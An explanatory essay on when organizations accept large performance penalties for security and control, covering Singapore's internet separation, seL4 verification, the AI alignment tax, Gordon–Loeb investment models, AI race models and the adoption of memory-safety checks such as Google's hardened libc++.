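# When Organizations Willingly Pay Large Performance Penalties for Control and Security

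## What counts as a penalty and when it is paid willingly

Organizations can often make their computer systems safer, or bring them more firmly under their own control, by accepting systems that are slower, more expensive or less capable than the best available. How much they accept varies widely. In June 2016 Singapore's government defended a plan to cut about 100,000 staff computers off from the internet. The prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, admitted that "it will slow us down in terms of day-to-day productivity" but called the step absolutely necessary, according to SecurityWeek's *Singapore PM Defends Government Internet Blockage*. Commercial software makers, by contrast, seldom adopt a protection against memory attacks that slows programs by more than roughly 10%, as Szekeres, Payer and colleagues found in *SoK* (2013), a survey of such protections.

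A performance penalty is the speed, capability, money or time an organization gives up for more control or security. Its willingness to pay is the largest penalty it accepts.

Most of the evidence comes from outside artificial intelligence. Commercial software makers decide how much speed to give up for protection against attackers, knowing that their customers can switch to a competitor. Some governments keep internal computers off the internet, a practice called network separation. Defence and intelligence agencies do their secret work on classified systems, apart from the ordinary market in computing. A few engineering groups use formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification. Makers of aircraft and other dangerous equipment must gather evidence that their software is correct before selling it. Some states pay extra for sovereign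 technology, chosen or built so that no foreign power controls its supply, operation or data. AI developers now face a similar trade-off when they spend effort making their systems behave well.

Network separation comes in degrees, and the air gap is at the strict end. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015), a US government body, defines an air gap as an interface where two systems have no physical connection and data crosses only by hand, under human control. An official can therefore carry a file across on a disk without breaking the air gap. Staff can also keep internet access when networks are separated. Singapore's government said it would install separate internet terminals in its offices for those who needed them, as Global Voices reported in *Singapore Plans to Pull the Plug on Internet Access for Public Servants* (2016).

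The best-known product of formal verification is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may access. Its developers proved that the machine code, on two processor families, does what an abstract specification describes and nothing else. They also proved that the system protects data from unauthorized changes and disclosure. The seL4 project warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A buyer of verified software can therefore be nearly certain that the program matches its specification, but the specification can still be wrong.

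An assurance level is a grade in a standard that sets how much evidence of correctness a system needs. In DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, the grade depends on how much harm a failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect). The International Federation of Airworthiness places flight controls and the autopilot at level A, braking at B and flight management at C. Developers have to trace every line of code to a requirement and test every requirement, more rigorously at higher levels, so an autopilot needs stronger evidence than a seat-back screen.

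### Slower running, dearer building, later arrival

AI researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system behave as intended, compared with building it without that effort, the alignment tax. The earliest work listed in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry is a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add. According to the LessWrong entry on the term, the word "tax" can mislead because it covers developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a level where alignment makes the system useless and the only choice is between an unaligned AI and none. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees two ways to deal with the cases in between. Companies and governments can become willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it to a level that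 companies and governments are willing to pay.

Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned system.
- A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the system, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate its answers.
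- A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time between having a trained but unaligned model and having one aligned well enough to release.

Leike also gave rough estimates for two of them. He guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, and by the time he wrote, a team reusing the code and data could produce a fairly good model in three. He did not expect that saving to last, since more capable models would eventually need new methods.

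The same division works for any technology. The performance tax is slower running. A program with extra safety checks uses more processor time whenever it runs, and a civil servant who has to change machines to look something up loses a few minutes every time. The development tax is the added expense of building the technology. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says that designing, documenting, writing and proving it took about 25 person-years, and estimates that it could repeat the work in under ten. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the technology can be used, such as the time that testing adds before an aircraft maker's first delivery.

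These penalties matter more to some organizations than others. A developer with millions of users can spread a one-time development cost across all of them, but a slowdown affects every user on every run. Delay does much more harm when a developer is racing competitors than when nobody else is selling a similar product. Developers can also trade one penalty for another. InstructGPT at first did worse than its base model on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back into training, which took extra development work.

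The oversight cost is the part of the penalty for safer AI that comes from monitoring a system, reviewing its output, restricting its use and holding back its release, rather than from training it. It can fall under any of Leike's headings. For example, he counts the cautious restrictions on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as a performance tax because they interfered with some legitimate uses.

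### Counting lost performance in computing power

Researchers usually measure the performance tax as a fall in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's score on a set of general tests after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it in much the same way for reasoning ability, and counts no tax if the score holds or rises. These numbers are easy to produce, but they don't show how much the loss matters to a customer. A three-point drop might make no difference, or it might make the product useless.

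Leike proposed measuring the tax in a unit closer to money, the extra computing power that the aligned model needs at inference (when it answers questions) to match the unaligned model's performance. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. One simple way to use the extra power is "best-of-n", in which the model answers the same question n times and the developer keeps the best answer. If an aligned model always needs two attempts to match what the unaligned model does in one, it uses twice the computing power, so the tax is 100%.

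Now suppose the aligned model needs four attempts, but only on 10% of tasks. Over 100 tasks, the unaligned model runs 100 times. The aligned model runs once on each of 90 tasks and four times on each of the other 10, which makes 130 runs and a tax of 30%. In general, if a share p of tasks needs n attempts each, the tax is p × (n − 1). Leike gives 40% because he multiplied four runs by 10%, which counts as extra the one run that each hard task would have needed anyway. By the same method, the tax in his first example would be 200%. A reader pointed out the mistake in a comment on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a forum post that reproduces the passage.

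The unit also works well for ordinary software, where a protection that makes a program take 10% longer uses 10% more processor time, but it has gaps. The formula leaves out the work of picking the best of the n answers. Some lost abilities will not come back however many times the model tries. And a tax means little unless the level of safety is fixed, because a developer can always lower the tax by doing less safety work. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, addresses this last problem by measuring the capability lost in bringing a model up to a set safety target, either on a fixed group of tests or as an equivalent amount of training compute.

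### Chosen, conditional and mandated penalties

To judge how willingly an organization bore a penalty, we need to know why it bore it as well as how large it was. A penalty is chosen if the organization could have refused it and carried on as before. It is conditional if a seller accepts it to win a particular sale, and mandated if a law, rule or purchasing requirement imposes it on every covered actor. The line between conditional and mandated penalties depends on the seller's other options. A firm with plenty of civilian customers can turn down a demanding government contract, but a firm that sells only to that government has almost as little choice about the contract's terms as it would about a law.

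Suppose a firm values the added security at V and the penalty is P. If it accepts the penalty freely, V must be at least P. If a contract worth C depends on accepting, we can infer only that V + C is at least P, and V may well be zero. The same is true of a mandate, where C is what the firm would lose by breaking the law or leaving the market. Accepting the penalty therefore shows that V is at least P only when the choice is free. A firm that freely turns a protection down values it at less than P, and one that gives up a contract to avoid it must value it at less than P − C.

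The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification is a recent example of a conditional penalty. Skadden's *DoD Finalizes DFARS Cybersecurity Certification Rule* (2025) explains that from November 10, 2025, contractors had to comply with security standards to win certain Pentagon contracts, with the requirement phased in over three years. A second phase, due a year later, would have required many contractors to pass an independent assessment, but the Pentagon suspended it in July 2026. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites government research suggesting that the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work, and an estimated compliance cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion. If the research was right, many suppliers valued the contracts and the added security together at less than the cost of certification. But this was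 a forecast, and the suspension came before anyone could see how many suppliers would leave.

Pentagon officials insisted that they were not reducing cybersecurity, and in one sense they were right. *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) reported that contractors still had to meet the existing requirements for protecting sensitive information. The Pentagon also kept self-assessments while it began a 60-day review, according to *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026). But at least for the time being, it dropped the outside check on whether contractors were telling the truth. It wanted that check, but was unwilling to lose suppliers over it.

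A state that imposes a rule on its own staff is making a choice. Singapore's civil servants did not volunteer to lose internet access at their desks, but the government pays their salaries and gets less work done if they slow down, so it bears the penalty it ordered. If it had given the same order to private banks, the penalty would have been a mandate, and evidence of what the state was willing to impose on others.

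Singapore's government is also an insulated actor, meaning that it can accept a penalty without losing customers or revenue to rivals or being driven out by them. Citizens cannot switch to a faster tax authority, for example. Its choice is good evidence of what penalties such actors will accept, but much weaker evidence about a company in a crowded market. A company may also count less of the damage from a failure. Much of that damage may be external harm, which falls on people other than the organization that chose the system, and a firm that considers only its own losses will leave it out of V.

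### Words, deeds and the real alternative

An organization can state that it is willing to accept a penalty, or reveal it by acting. Lee's remarks in June 2016 were a statement, while the disconnection itself, which Fortune (2016) reported was due by May 2017, is the kind of act that reveals willingness. When the two conflict, the act is the better guide, because a promise to put security first requires no sacrifice until somebody has to give something up. Much of what people write about AI still consists of statements and expectations. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, predicts that developers are more likely to use safety techniques that are simple to implement and reduce capability only slightly. That is plausible, but the test is what developers ship. Even acts need careful interpretation, since a firm that never measured a slowdown has not shown that it was willing to accept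 it.

Whether a cost counts as a penalty also depends on the organization's alternatives. seL4 was very expensive to build compared with everyday software, but a customer who needs strong assurance cannot use everyday software. The relevant comparison is with other ways of getting that assurance, such as a conventional evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for grading product security. Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for evaluation at the scheme's level 6. That comes to about $8.7 million for seL4, and the evaluation would give less assurance than the proof. The comparison deserves some caution because the group is describing its own product, but the proof may carry no penalty for such a customer.

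Whether InstructGPT carried a tax also depends on the comparison. It scored lower than its base model on some standard tests, which counts as a tax if those scores are the standard. Customers judged it differently, because base models are awkward to use and do not try to help. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. Human evaluators even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had examples to work from. For those users the tax was negative, though Leike notes that the comparison left out content restrictions, which might have added to the tax.

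The opposite mistake is to measure the penalty against an option the organization never had. Suppose a foreign government bans the export of its best chips to a country, and that country then builds slower ones. This does not show that the country would give up the best chips for control, because the ban had already made them unavailable. The penalty it chose is the performance gap between the fastest chips it could still have bought and the ones it built.

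## What economic models say about when to pay

In the simplest economic model, the value V that an organization places on a safeguard is the fall in the probability of a failure, multiplied by the loss that the organization itself would suffer. If the safeguard lowers the yearly probability from q₀ to q₁, and the organization's own loss would be L, it should accept a yearly penalty P when

(q₀ − q₁) × L > P

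Suppose a firm has $1 billion in yearly revenue. A safer version of its product would cost it $100 million a year, or 10% of revenue, and would cut the yearly risk of a disastrous failure from 5% to 1%. The firm breaks even on the safer version if a failure would cost it $2.5 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.04). If a failure would cost less, the firm does better to keep the riskier product.

Two and a half years' revenue is a large loss, and other people often bear much of the damage. If the firm bears only a fifth of the harm, the total harm has to reach $12.5 billion before the penalty is worth paying. Competition also raises the threshold, because customers may leave when the product becomes slower or more expensive, so a $100 million penalty could cost $300 million.

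| Yearly cost to the firm | Share of the harm it bears | Break-even loss to the firm | Break-even total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | all | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $100 million | one fifth | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| $300 million | all | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $300 million | one fifth | $7.5 billion | $37.5 billion |

Most of the extra $200 million is a loss to the firm but not to society, since the customers who leave buy from another firm. If every firm adopted the safeguard at once, none would gain customers by refusing it, and the cost would fall towards $100 million. The external harm would remain, because a rule requiring rivals to adopt the safeguard does not make a firm pay for its victims' losses.

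Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If this firm is worth $2 billion, no failure would cost them enough to justify the safeguard, however much it harmed other people.

### Choosing how much security to buy

The break-even rule suits a safeguard that a firm must take or leave. Often a firm can choose how much to spend, and the standard model of that choice comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Their firm holds some valuable information. An attack comes with probability t and succeeds with probability v, and a successful one costs the firm L, so the expected loss is v × t × L. Spending z on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v). The firm picks the z that maximizes

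[v − S(z, v)] × tL − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

In one example, a firm is so exposed that every attack would succeed, and its expected loss is $400,000. The first $100,000 of security spending halves the chance that an attack succeeds, which cuts the expected loss by $200,000. A second $100,000 would lower that chance from a half to a third, cutting the expected loss by only about $67,000 more. The best choice is to stop at $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss.

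Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of the function S, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. They assumed that the firm is risk-neutral (it cares only about the average outcome) and decides once, about a single threat. They also assumed that extra spending always helps, but by less and less, and that there is no fixed cost.

In one of the two families, the firm should spend nothing on its most vulnerable information. With one set of numbers, security was worth buying only when an attack's chance of success was between roughly 10% and 70%. Below that range the information was already fairly safe, and above it spending reduced the risk too little to be worthwhile. Leaving an obviously weak system alone may therefore be a sound choice for a firm that counts only its own losses.

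Whether the 37% limit held more generally was still an open question in 2002. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds for any S that is "log-convex", meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Protections that work independently of each other meet this condition if the firm buys the most cost-effective ones first. Assuming an attack is certain, let z* be the best amount to spend, p* the risk that remains, and r the ratio z*/(p*L). Log-convexity implies that the original risk v is at least p* × eʳ. Spending as a share of the original expected loss, z*/(vL), is therefore at most r × e⁻ʳ, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

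The limit fails when a firm can remove a threat completely by spending a fixed sum, a case Willemson considered in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. As spending approaches that sum, each dollar removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk. Willemson found cases within Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions where the best amount to spend was close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition on how smoothly the risk falls, it came close to 100%.

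Gordon and Loeb note that fixed costs also raise total spending as a share of the expected loss, and that a large enough fixed cost makes any spending a mistake. Many performance penalties are similarly all-or-nothing. For example, a computer either has an internet connection or does not. The firm in the earlier example, at break-even, pays $100 million to reduce an expected loss of $125 million a year (5% of $2.5 billion). That is 80% of the expected loss, more than twice the Gordon–Loeb limit, but it is still reasonable because no cheaper version of the safeguard was available. If the firm could spend any amount it chose, and the log-convex condition held, it would spend as much as $100 million only if a failure would cost it more than about $5.4 billion.

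Some penalties can also be temporary. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) describes a firm that can adjust its spending over time and faces attacks that each raise the chance of another soon afterwards. In the simulations, a firm that adjusted its spending in response to attacks did much better than one that fixed it in advance.

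Gordon and Loeb warn that their model does not cover national assets or catastrophic losses. An organization facing ruin is unlikely to be risk-neutral, and they expect more risk-averse organizations to spend more. They also leave out disagreements between senior managers and the firm's head of security. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes a related point about AI, that how much usefulness a safety measure sacrifices is an important predictor of whether it is politically feasible, but perhaps not the main one.

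### Why markets provide too little security

A firm that follows the break-even rule can still provide too little security, because L covers only its own losses. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates this with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that liability gave banks a reason to spend money on security and also led them to spend it more effectively.

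Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's example that computer owners might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. In Lelarge's model of a network where an infected computer can infect others, each owner who buys protection makes everyone else safer without being paid for it, so owners as a group always buy too little. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise concluded that American firms may rationally underinvest in cybersecurity because some of the damage falls on others.

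Even buyers willing to pay for their own security may not get it, because they cannot tell which products are secure. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated the problem with used cars. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so a buyer will pay at most the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only the lemons remain on sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

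Software buyers can easily compare speed and price, but not how well programs would withstand a skilled attacker. A program that runs 10% slower because it is better protected therefore looks worse to them than a faster rival whose maker merely claims it is secure. Anderson and Moore (2007) argue in *Information Security Economics - and Beyond* that this is why developers get no reward for strengthening their code.

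Independent testing could help buyers recognize secure products, provided that they can trust the tester to reject insecure ones. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the party relying on a product evaluated it. Under the Common Criteria, Anderson notes, the seller pays a commercial laboratory to do so, which gives the laboratory a reason to please the seller. Anderson and Moore add that some schemes are so badly run that approved products are less secure than products chosen at random.

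The pressure to ship early makes the problem worse. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch, so an early lead can decide who wins the whole market. Anderson therefore considers it perfectly rational for a software company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security would also make development harder for the outside developers whose applications attract users to a new platform.

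Jan Leike applies the same reasoning to AI in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since businesses that use AI models through an API can switch easily. But he thinks a developer using AI for alignment research could accept a tenfold or even hundredfold penalty, because that work does not compete for customers. If the research would otherwise use computing power worth 1% of the cost of developing a new AI system, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%.

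### When developers race for a prize

A firm that is slower than its rivals loses some customers in an ordinary market, but in a race it may lose everything to whoever finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

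A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team hates losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it would have done anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams. A team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the loss:

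s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

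Knowledge of capabilities usually increases the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety, and so does a team that knows it is weak. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but it may not if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

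In this model, a disaster hurts every team as much as it hurts the team that caused it, but the teams still cut safety. Making developers bear the damage from their failures would therefore not be enough to stop a race.

Paul Christiano's second way of dealing with the alignment tax was to reduce it. A model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues suggests that this might not make AI safer either. In the model, each company chooses from a range of systems, and the higher-performing ones are less safe. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains what can happen after a safety breakthrough improves these options. Suppose a company's best system scores 100 for performance, with a 5% risk of disaster. After the breakthrough, the company could keep the score of 100 and halve the risk, or keep the 5% risk and raise the score to 120. If its rivals choose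 120, it has a strong reason to do the same, and the risk stays at 5%.

People who feel safer take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Seat belts and bicycle helmets lose some of their benefit this way but usually keep most of it. Competition can eliminate a safety measure's benefit completely. Total risk can even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to hold in practice.

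Cheaper safety reduces risk when companies are already close to the highest performance they can reach at a reasonable cost. They can't easily turn the savings into more performance, so they become safer instead. Small safety improvements therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already near that limit. More cautious companies still have room to speed up, and only a large improvement is sure to make them safer.

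Subsidies can also fail to improve safety, for similar reasons. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) modelled competitors who split their spending between safety and performance. Subsidizing the more safety-conscious competitors did not reliably make the outcome safer unless they cared much more about safety than the others.

The most recent of these models, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), has three laboratories deciding how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each counts only its own share of that loss. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, the same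 progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are inputs to the model, not predictions. The model is more useful for separating two motives to hurry, which are the contest for first place and each laboratory's counting only its own share of the harm. Removing only the contest closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. Averaging over both orders of removing the two motives puts the contest's contribution at 65%. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so its large contribution partly reflects that choice.

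A single laboratory that slows down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. The race would also end if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. Actual releases fall well short of this because they are late and incomplete.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race game on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move also earned more money immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if the player won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling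 behind. The researchers looked for these two patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and a short game differs greatly from running an AI company. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that larger personal losses always make competitors more careful.

### Four predictions to test

According to the models, organizations should accept larger penalties under four conditions. Real cases often meet several at once. A defence ministry has no commercial rivals, bears the harm from its own leaks and cannot undo a leak once an enemy has learned the secret, so researchers cannot tell from its choices alone which condition matters most. The best tests are cases where one condition changes and the others stay roughly the same.

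1. Organizations accept larger penalties when the losses from failure fall on them. A change in liability should change what firms are willing to pay, even if the danger stays the same.
2. They accept larger penalties when they have no rivals or when the same rule binds all their rivals. Firms that refuse a safeguard on their own should object less to a rule that imposes it on everyone, and should resist a rule that leaves some competitors free.
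3. They accept larger penalties when buyers can see the added safety. Sellers should give up more speed where customers can test a product or trust its certificate, and very little where they have only the seller's word.
4. They accept larger penalties when nobody can undo the failure. A company that can fix a fault with next week's update has less reason to slow down than one whose mistake would be permanent. This should hold more strongly for governments than for companies, because shareholders' losses stop once their shares are worthless.

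## Measured slowdowns and the choices of commercial software makers

Commercial software gives unusually direct evidence of how much speed organizations will give up for security, because engineers can measure how much a protection slows a program and anyone can see whether software makers ship it. Much of the evidence concerns memory errors. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) reports that these bugs have made up about two thirds of the critical vulnerabilities in systems such as Windows, Linux, Android and iOS for over twenty years.

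A program keeps its data in numbered memory locations. In C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that the program uses only the right ones. Suppose a program reserves 20 locations for a user's name, and the next location records whether the user is an administrator. If the program never checks the length of the name, an attacker can type 21 characters and overwrite the administrator setting. This is called a spatial error. A temporal error happens when a program keeps using a location after giving it up. By then, the location may hold data that an attacker supplied. Languages such as Java and Python prevent both kinds of error by checking accesses and managing memory automatically, which makes programs slower.

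### The 10% threshold

Szekeres and colleagues compared protections that engineers can add to existing C and C++ programs. They recorded how much each one slowed programs down and whether the industry used it. The table gives a selection.

| Protection | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to run data as code | 0% | 0% | yes |
| Loading libraries at random addresses | 0% | 0% | yes |
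| Stack cookies (a secret value that reveals some overwriting) | 0% | 5% | yes |
| Shadow stack (a second copy of return addresses) | 5% | 12% | no |
| Loading the main program at a random address too, on 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | no |
| Write Integrity Testing (limits on where each instruction can write) | 10% | 25% | no |
| Control-flow integrity (limits on where a program can jump) | 16% | 45% | no |
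| Baggy Bounds Checking (cheaper, incomplete bounds checks) | 60% | 127% | no |
| SoftBound (full bounds checks) | 67% | 150% | no |
| SoftBound with CETS (full protection against both kinds of error) | 116% | 300% | no |

The paper is best known for its adoption threshold of roughly 10%, but its own figures suggest a lower one. Every protection in use caused almost no slowdown on average, and the shadow stack was not in use even though it slowed programs by only 5%. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5%, and the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, a contest for new defences, reflected the same view.

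Attackers could defeat all of the protections that slowed software only slightly, and Szekeres and colleagues list real attacks on Internet Explorer, Firefox and Adobe Flash that did so. The protections that caused larger slowdowns were therefore still needed, but software makers were turning them down even though they would have stopped attacks the makers knew about.

Linux offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same organizations decided whether to use the same protection in two cases. The protection loads code at a random address, which makes it harder for an attacker to know which addresses to target. Most Linux distributions used it for libraries, where it caused no slowdown, but left the main program at a fixed address because moving it would have slowed 32-bit machines by about 10%. The comparison is imperfect because the protection was also less effective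 on 32-bit machines, which have so few possible addresses that an attacker can often find the right one by trying many of them.

Most of the other comparisons have a bigger problem because the slow protections often broke programs too. Many raised false alarms when a protected program used an unprotected library, and a false alarm can crash a working program. Szekeres and colleagues considered the overheads of Write Integrity Testing and control-flow integrity low, and blamed compatibility for their failure to be adopted. They gave the same explanation for PointGuard, an earlier scheme that encrypted the addresses a program stores. Baggy Bounds Checking is more informative because they listed no compatibility problem for it, yet it had a 60% slowdown and was not adopted. A very large slowdown therefore seems enough to prevent adoption, but for slowdowns between about 5% and 20%, the comparison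 cannot separate the effects of speed and compatibility.

The percentages are also rough because most come from the developers of each protection, who used different machines and sometimes different test programs. The tests mainly involved heavy calculation, which tends to make the slowdown look larger than it would be on a server that spends much of its time moving data.

Developers accept far larger slowdowns when customers don't experience them. Two of the most widely used tools for finding memory errors are AddressSanitizer, which slows programs by 73%, and Valgrind's Memcheck, which makes them about ten times slower. Developers run these tools in testing and ship the program without them. The models of competition predict this difference, because slow tests don't drive customers to a rival.

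Many commercial programs are also written in Java, Python and similar languages, even though these are slower than C++. Watson and colleagues note that these languages are popular for software that can tolerate the overhead. But developers also like them for their convenience, so their popularity doesn't show how much speed anyone would give up for safety alone.

### A protection that cost 0.3%

A decade after the survey, Google added bounds checks to most of its services. It used a hardened version of libc++, a C++ standard library that provides common data structures such as lists and strings. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reported an average slowdown of 0.30%, which the company called surprisingly low.

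The checks slow programs only slightly, partly because a C++ vector (a type of list) already records its length, so the library only has to compare the requested position with that number. SoftBound had to keep a separate record of the limits for every pointer (a stored memory address) and look it up whenever the program used one. Compilers can also remove a check when they can prove that it will always pass. The slowdown was 0.35% before Google found and removed one unnecessary check itself.

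The 67% and 0.3% slowdowns come from different protections tested on different programs, so they don't show how much faster bounds checking has become. The hardened library checks only the standard data structures, so a program that handles raw pointers directly can still go out of bounds. It also doesn't prevent most temporal errors. Google measured the slowdown across its real services, while SoftBound's figure came from calculation-heavy tests.

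The library's designers had also aimed to keep the slowdown small. Their proposal, *Hardening in libc++*, gave performance heavy priority and set strict criteria for including any check in the main production mode. The LLVM project, which maintains the library, now offers several levels of checking and recommends the "fast" one to most projects. The slowdown is therefore small partly because the designers left out time-consuming checks.

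Google introduced the library in its Chrome browser in 2022. For its servers, it began with internal tests, which exposed hundreds of bugs. It then ran the checks in pre-production systems so developers could fix problems, and extended them to live services over several months. By November 2024 the checks were on by default across its server-side production systems, including the parts of Search, Gmail and YouTube where speed matters most.

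The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some of which had been in the code for over a decade. Fixing them cut the rate of segmentation faults by 30%. These are crashes that happen when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access. Google expected the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year. The checks also disrupted a simulated attack by Google's own security staff, and would have prevented an earlier one.

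Even a 0.3% slowdown is expensive at Google's size, and the company says the rollout required substantial computing resources. An operator with a million fully used servers would need about 3,000 more to do the same work.

Google worked with Apple on the library, and *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025), an article in the engineering magazine *ACM Queue*, describes the rollout. According to the article's figures, quoted in *C++26 is done!* (Sutter, 2026), only five Google services opted out completely, because of concerns about reliability or performance. Sutter also reports that programmers switched off individual checks in just seven places, all chosen by the security team to recover speed in code it knew to be correct.

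These numbers show that the checks were tolerable almost everywhere, but not that hundreds of teams each chose to accept the slowdown. Google decided centrally and turned the checks on by default, so a team had to act to avoid them. The average also hides some variation, since a service that mostly reads long lists would slow down more than one that mostly waits for a database.

Google chose to adopt the checks, so it must have valued them more than the performance it lost. But a company that accepts a 0.3% slowdown might still refuse a 5% one. Google also got much of the benefit itself, because it runs the services that would otherwise have crashed and employs the engineers who would have had to find the bugs. A company that sells software for other people to run would have gained less from the same checks. The change since 2013 is therefore better evidence that protection came to cause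 smaller slowdowns than that software makers became more willing to accept them.

### Who has the checks in 2026

Other C++ developers can now make the same choice. Dargo (2026) explains in *C++26* that all three major versions of the C++ standard library already offer hardened modes, but that these modes differ. The next edition of the language standard, C++26, gives them a common specification. Apple has added hardening options to Xcode, its programming tools, according to BSSw, a site about scientific software. An Apple engineer has also reported restricting about 4 million lines of WebKit, the company's browser engine, to a safer subset of C++. The restrictions would have prevented most past attacks on the engine.

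The standard itself was still awaiting approval in late 2026. The committee finished its technical work in March, but the first international ballot failed. The objections were mainly about contracts, a feature that lets programmers state conditions their code relies on. The specification for hardening uses this feature. Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* that the committee kept contracts, extended them, and completed the work again in November. A second ballot was due to follow.

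Even after approval, hardening will not reach every program automatically. Think-cell's *Trip Report* points out that it applies only if developers enable a hardened version of the library, although Sutter presents it as an improvement they get by recompiling their code. The software vendor Whole Tomato adds that how they enable it depends on the compiler, because the standard does not specify a method. Developers can still turn off checks where they need the most speed. A company that cares little about security can thus meet the new standard without the protection.

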